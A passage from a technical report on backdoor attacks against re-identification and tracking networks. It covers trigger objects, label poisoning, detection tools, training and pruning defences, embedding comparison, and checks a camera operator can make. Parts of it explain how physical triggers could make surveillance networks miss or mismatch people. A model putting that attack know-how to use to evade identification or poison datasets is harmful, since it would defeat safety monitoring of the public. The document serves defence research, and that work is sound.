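Visibility is less certain. A sticker ten centimetres wide on the back of a car 1.8 metres wide would cover only about 14 of the 256 pixels across a typical input picture, and the camera might see the back only part of the time. If a car approaches for 60 frames and then shows its back for 40, a perfectly effective sticker gives the tracklet a similarity of 0.83 to the true car and 0.55 to the false one, so the attack fails. A roof rack would be visible from more sides, especially to a high camera, but many more cars have one. Unlike a shoulder bag, a sticker keeps its shape,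 so pasted stickers might look more like real ones than the pasted bags did.

False labels would be much harder to spot in a vehicle dataset than in a pedestrian one. In a pedestrian dataset, a reviewer can see that pictures labelled as one person show somebody else. If an attacker swaps the labels of two silver hatchbacks of the same model and blurs the plates, a reviewer may have no way to tell. Sun and colleagues painted purple bags into 20% of their training pictures, and the same rate in VeRi-776 would mean about 7,600 pictures.

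A forced match may also be easier to prepare. Fortier and colleagues impersonated an unknown speaker by using the trigger for the most similar voice in the training data. An attacker could likewise use the trigger for a training car of the target's model and colour, and the resemblance would last until someone repainted the target. But the trigger might also match the attacker's car to every other car of that kind. If the target is a common model of car, the attacker might do nearly as well by driving an identical one without a trigger.

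An experiment on vehicles would therefore need to include other cars of the target's model in the gallery. It should also check that the trigger has more effect than an ordinary obstruction. *Weakly-supervised Part-Attention and Mentored Networks for Vehicle Re-Identification* (2021) describes a version of the VeRi-776 queries that could serve as the comparison, with random patches of colour pasted over the cars.

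## Finding and removing backdoors in matching models

Most tools for finding backdoors in classifiers need a list of classes. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, takes a trained classifier and some clean pictures. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign all the pictures to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the rest, that change may be the attacker's trigger.

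Engineers usually discard the classifier before deploying a re-ID network, which leaves no classes to search. A developer who trained the network in-house may still have the classifier and could search the 751 training identities of Market-1501 one by one. If the backdoor works for only one wearer and one target, the search has to cover all 563,250 ordered pairs of identities. DT-IBA, Sun and colleagues' invisible attack, computes a different pattern for every picture, so there is no single pattern to find.

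STRIP, another common method, blends each input picture with others and checks whether the predicted class stays unusually constant, which suggests a backdoor trigger. It needs class probabilities, which an embedding doesn't provide. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* compares ten earlier detection methods and lists none of them as evaluated on an open-set task.

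A search could work without classes by looking for a small pattern that makes pictures of different people produce nearly the same embedding. There are detectors for networks without a classifier. *EmInspector* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites one for pre-trained encoders, which turn pictures into vectors for other software to use.

### Checking the training pictures

Altering a picture often leaves traces in its fine detail. Zeng and colleagues used these traces to build a filter, a network that learns to tell clean pictures from copies with simulated triggers. Sun and colleagues trained the filter on clean pictures from each re-ID dataset, then tested it on equal numbers of clean pictures and pictures altered by DT-IBA. It passed 99.46% of the clean pictures on Market-1501 and 99.87% on DukeMTMC-reID, but caught only 1.31% and 2.74% of the altered ones.

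At those rates, a developer who filtered the poisoned Market-1501 training set would remove about 64 of the roughly 4,850 altered pictures, along with about 44 clean ones. The simulated triggers were probably cruder than DT-IBA's changes. A stricter threshold might catch more, but the paper gives results for only one threshold.

DT-IBA's false labels are easier to find than its pixel changes. About half of the identities in Market-1501 receive pictures of someone else, so a reviewer who checked ten identities at random would have a 99.9% chance of picking at least one affected identity. Counting the pictures per identity would expose an attack with a single target, but not DT-IBA, because it barely changes the distribution of these counts, as Sun and colleagues showed by plotting them.

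Software could do the reviewer's job by computing embeddings with a network from another source and flagging any identity whose pictures form two distant groups. But each identity has only a dozen or so pictures, taken from several sides by several cameras, so correct pictures can also form separate groups. Two older methods, spectral signatures and activation clustering, look for unusual pictures within a large class. An identity with 13 false pictures and 17 correct ones has too little data for reliable statistics, and the false pictures are hardly outliers.

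A search for near-duplicates avoids this problem. If the attacker added altered copies of Carla's pictures under Dev's name, the originals are still in the dataset under hers. Consecutive video frames of one person also look nearly identical, so the search should report only pairs with different labels. A fainter trigger leaves each copy closer to its original, so invisible attacks are easier to find this way. If the attacker replaced the originals, the developer needs a trusted earlier copy of the dataset for comparison. Of these checks, only that last comparison would detect clean-label poisoning.

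Tracking datasets also need a check for missing boxes. A developer can run a detector from another source over the training frames and list every person it detects who has no box in the dataset. This would probably catch the people in blue T-shirts whom Ma and colleagues left unboxed, but it could also list people whom honest annotators skipped because they were far away or half hidden.

### Defences during training

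The classifier still exists during training, so defences designed for classification can work then. Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense (CBD) assumes that networks learn a trigger faster than the real task. It trains one network briefly, so that this network mostly learns the backdoor. It then trains a second network, penalising any information shared with the first and adjusting the weight of each training picture.

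Sun and colleagues tried CBD on their purple-bag attack, DiffPhysBA. Each cell gives the percentage without CBD and then with it.

| Network and training data | BA | ASR, painted bags | ASR, real bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, Market-1501 | 95.96 → 94.75 | 96.38 → 91.67 | 94.40 → 86.50 |
| PCB, Market-1501 | 95.16 → 91.80 | 95.78 → 94.03 | 69.40 → 66.79 |
| Swin, MSMT17 | 71.05 → 65.96 | 88.58 → 86.71 | 83.20 → 80.06 |
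| PCB, MSMT17 | 68.08 → 62.33 | 87.21 → 83.20 | 82.26 → 75.06 |

With real bags, the attack's success fell by at most 7.9 percentage points. In two of the four cases, CBD lowered benign accuracy by more than it lowered the attack's success with real bags. CBD also didn't prevent evasion. With painted bags, the wearer appeared in the defended networks' top ten results in at most 6.59% of searches.

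Sun and colleagues think CBD failed because their triggers resemble ordinary features of pedestrians. This is plausible because a re-ID network should use bags to recognise people, and may not learn the trigger bag much faster than it learns a coat.

Another approach clips each picture's gradient and adds noise, which limits how much any one picture can change the network. It should work better against a few poisoned pictures than against the 20% in DiffPhysBA or the 37.5% in DT-IBA. It would also weaken the effect of the few clean pictures available for each identity.

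### Pruning a finished network

Fine-pruning removes neurons in a trained network that stay inactive on clean images, in the hope that only the trigger activates them, and then retrains the rest of the network. The road-sign network that Gu and colleagues backdoored had neurons of this kind.

In both re-ID studies, Sun and colleagues pruned the last two layers of the first and last blocks of the network until 5% of the neurons remained. ASR and benign accuracy fell together. For DT-IBA they fell at similar rates, so weakening the backdoor would have meant losing much of the network's accuracy. With DiffPhysBA, the neurons that respond to the trigger may be the same ones that respond to bags. Those neurons would also be active on clean pictures, and removing them would reduce the network's accuracy.

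Retraining on new clean pictures is a gentler alternative, but it only weakened the T-shirt backdoor in Ma and colleagues' detector. Nobody appears to have measured how well a re-ID backdoor survives retraining at a new site, although many operators have to retrain to get acceptable accuracy.

### Repainting suspicious regions

For each incoming picture, Februus uses Grad-CAM to find the region that most influenced the network's output, cuts it out and fills the hole with an image generator. DT-IBA's changes cover the whole picture, so most of them survive. Sun and colleagues measured an ASR of 93.75% on Market-1501 after the repair. They don't say which network they used, and some of their networks had a lower ASR without any defence, so Februus may have had almost no effect.

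Their Grad-CAM maps also show that the most influential regions lie on the body or clothing in both clean and altered pictures. Repainting those regions would remove much of what a re-ID network uses to recognise anyone. A bag is more compact and should be easier to repaint, but the software would also have to repaint innocent people's bags. The main text of *DiffPhysBA* reports no test of Februus.

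In trackers, a defence that inspects crops or embeddings can't help when the detector misses the person, as in Zhang and Lang's attack, because there is no crop to inspect. The defence would have to examine the whole frame. For trackers that follow a single object, Li and colleagues report in *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* that their attack resisted a set of potential defences. No one seems to have published measurements of any backdoor defence on JDE or FairMOT.

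### Comparing the embeddings of two networks

The method in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* runs two networks on every picture and raises an alarm if they disagree. Two networks use different vector spaces, so their embeddings are not directly comparable. The researchers therefore train a translator, a single linear layer that converts one network's embedding $\mathbf{e}_1$ into the other's space. The score is

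$$s = \cos(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{e}_1 + \mathbf{c},\; \mathbf{e}_2),$$

where $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are the weights of the layer. Training it took about 13,000 unlabelled faces and a few seconds on an ordinary graphics card. If a trigger moves the embedding in only one of the networks, the score falls.

The researchers backdoored copies of FaceNet so that each matched one person with another, and kept 29 that worked well. They set the alarm threshold to wrongly flag 0.1%, 1% or 5% of clean pictures. The table shows the percentage of triggered pictures that the method missed when the trigger was a large checkerboard.

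| Pair of networks | 0.1% false alarms | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored FaceNet, translated to a clean FaceNet | 43.31 | 1.54 | 0.00 |
| Backdoored FaceNet, translated to InsightFace | 91.25 | 49.30 | 12.78 |
| Two FaceNets with different backdoors | 76.53 | 31.17 | 1.99 |

InsightFace is an off-the-shelf network with a different design and different training data, so its row best represents an operator who buys from two suppliers. Translating from InsightFace to the backdoored FaceNet instead reduced the misses at the 5% setting to 1.93%. The method works even when both networks have backdoors, provided the backdoors differ.

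An alarm doesn't prove there is a backdoor. At the 5% setting, pairs of clean networks also raised the alarm for 13% to 31% of the pictures with a trigger, perhaps because the pattern covered part of the face and affected the two networks differently.

False alarms would be a serious problem in a station. If the system checked one picture of each of 50,000 daily passengers at the 5% setting, it would raise about 2,500 false alarms a day, and 25 people with the trigger bag could easily go unnoticed among them. Sorting the alarms by clothing and accessories would help, because nearly everyone with that bag would set one off.

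For re-ID, an operator would need two networks, enough computing power to run both, and several thousand unlabelled crops from the site's own cameras. The method should detect evasion as well as forced matches, since it only requires the trigger to move the embedding. But two re-ID networks may often disagree about ordinary pedestrians at a site where neither was trained, so the operator would have to accept more false alarms or more misses.

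### Searching for the object

In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2021), Raj, Pal and Arora tried to identify the accessory that activates a backdoor. They trained 50 face classifiers with different triggers, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. Their method computes a patch of colour that makes a classifier assign clean faces to the attacker's target class. The patch doesn't have to look like a real object, so the method then finds the position and size at which each of 50 pictured accessories best matches it. Finally, it pastes the accessories onto clean faces and ranks the accessories by how often they produce the target class.

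For 74% of the networks, the top five included an accessory of the right type and colour. Simply pasting every accessory at many positions and sizes achieved this for 56%. Adding 101 unrelated objects to the collection lowered these figures to 68% and 38%.

The method is worse at deciding whether a network has a backdoor. In a test on ten clean and ten backdoored networks, it had to search every class, and it flagged half of the clean networks. Raj and colleagues suggest that the clean networks it flagged had accidental biases that work like backdoors. Even if they are right, a buyer couldn't use the result to tell whether someone had tampered with a network or trained it normally.

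A re-ID developer has no classes to test, but could paste each object onto pictures of different people and measure how much more similar their embeddings become. An untampered network would also produce more similar embeddings for two people with the same purple bag, so the developer would need a second network for comparison. Pasted bags also might not activate the backdoor reliably. In *DiffPhysBA*, networks trained on painted bags could usually still find people who carried a 3D-modelled bag.

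### Asking vision-language models

*From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) uses five vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, to check for suspicious stickers, makeup, inserted accessories or noise. A picture counted as poisoned if at least three models flagged it. The study sampled 100 pictures from each of three datasets, two of faces and one of ordinary objects.

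The five models' vote flagged all 37 poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged between 1.2% and 5.6% of the clean ones, depending on the dataset. With so few poisoned pictures, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 8%. The prompt also mentioned makeup and patches, the kinds of trigger in the test, which a real operator wouldn't know in advance. GPT-4.1 alone also flagged all 37, with fewer false alarms than the vote.

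Wahida and colleagues also repair the flagged pictures. They adjust the pixels until a classifier trained on clean data gives the correct label, and this always succeeded. But the repair requires the correct label, which in re-ID is the identity the operator is trying to find. An operator who had a network trained on clean data could also use it for the search.

The detection step could help check re-ID training data. If it wrongly flagged pictures at the same rates, a reviewer would have to check roughly 160 to 720 pictures in the Market-1501 training set, which is manageable. However, DiffPhysBA paints bags that are meant to look real, so a model that searches for anything unnatural might accept them. It would be better to have the model list everyone's accessories, because at a poisoning rate of 20%, one pedestrian in five has the same purple bag, which would be unusual on an ordinary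 street.

### Comparing copies from many participants

EmInspector is designed for federated learning, in which several organisations train copies of one network on their own pictures and a server averages the copies. Some organisations may send copies with a backdoor. The server runs every copy on the same small set of pictures and adds up how similar each copy's embeddings are to those of all the others. It then removes the copies with unusually high total similarity.

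This is the opposite of the model-pairing method, in which low similarity is suspicious. Attackers in federated learning train their copies to stay close to the shared network on clean pictures and to pull triggered pictures towards a common target. According to Qian and colleagues, this makes the embeddings from attackers' copies more stable than those from honest copies.

When 20% of participants were malicious, EmInspector lowered ASR on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small object images, from 96.89% to 17.71%, compared with 13.03% for a network that had not been attacked. Seven earlier defences left ASR above 99% in the same test. When there were no attackers, EmInspector excluded 35% of the honest participants, but this lowered the shared network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

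Several railway companies could use such a check if they trained a re-ID network together without sharing their footage. They would first have to test it on networks that learn from identity labels, because Qian and colleagues' networks learned without labels. A company that buys one finished network can't use it, since it has no other copies to compare.

### Who ran the tests

Sun and colleagues ran all the re-ID defence tests on their own attacks. They had little reason to adjust a defence until it worked, just as researchers who propose a defence have little reason to look for an attack that breaks it. No independent group appears to have repeated the tests on DT-IBA or DiffPhysBA.

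Abbasi and colleagues want researchers to evaluate defences against adaptive attackers, who know about the defence and try to get round it. Qian and colleagues tested EmInspector this way by letting the malicious participants use different target pictures, or different starting networks, to make their copies less alike. ASR on CIFAR-10 stayed below 16%. This is encouraging, but the people who designed the defence also designed these attacks.

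Abbasi and colleagues also observe that many older tools work against a reusable patch but work less well when the trigger changes with the picture, which fits the results for DT-IBA. The purple bag is a reusable trigger, so the older tools might do better against it than the few published tests suggest, particularly if a developer applied them before discarding the classifier.

### Checks an operator can make now

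An operator can run two re-ID networks on the same footage and compare their ranked lists without mapping one network's embeddings into the other's space. If one network repeatedly fails to match people with purple bags and the other matches them, the first needs investigation.

Ordinary mistakes would also cause many disagreements. In *DiffPhysBA*, the clean Swin and ConvNeXt networks trained on Market-1501 ranked volunteers carrying bags in the top ten results in 61% and 53% of searches, respectively. If their failures were independent, exactly one of the two would succeed in about half of all searches. The operator therefore has to look for a pattern across many searches, such as an object that the missed people share.

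The two networks also need different training data. Sun and colleagues used poisoned pictures to plant the same backdoor in six network designs, so two suppliers who trained on the same tampered dataset could deliver networks that make the same false match. There are few public re-ID datasets and they are widely used, so an operator should ask each supplier which ones it used and where it got its copy.

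A backdoor shows up in such a comparison only when someone with the trigger walks past. Staff can arrange this by filming a few volunteers with and without common bags, hats and coats. If the gallery contains both kinds of picture for each volunteer, the test can reveal both evasion and false matches between people with the same object. The test can't cover every object an attacker might choose, and it wouldn't reveal a trigger that is an invisible digital code.

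Checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents, can confirm that a downloaded dataset or set of weights is identical to the publisher's version. They would reveal changes to a copy on another website, but not a backdoor that the publisher had inserted. Abbasi and colleagues recommend tracking where weights come from as well as checking the training data.

For a joint tracker such as FairMOT, the operator can run a separate detector on a sample of frames and check the people that only one of the two models detected. Crowding and poor light will explain most of these differences, but if the tracker repeatedly misses people wearing the same T-shirt, the shirt may be a backdoor trigger.
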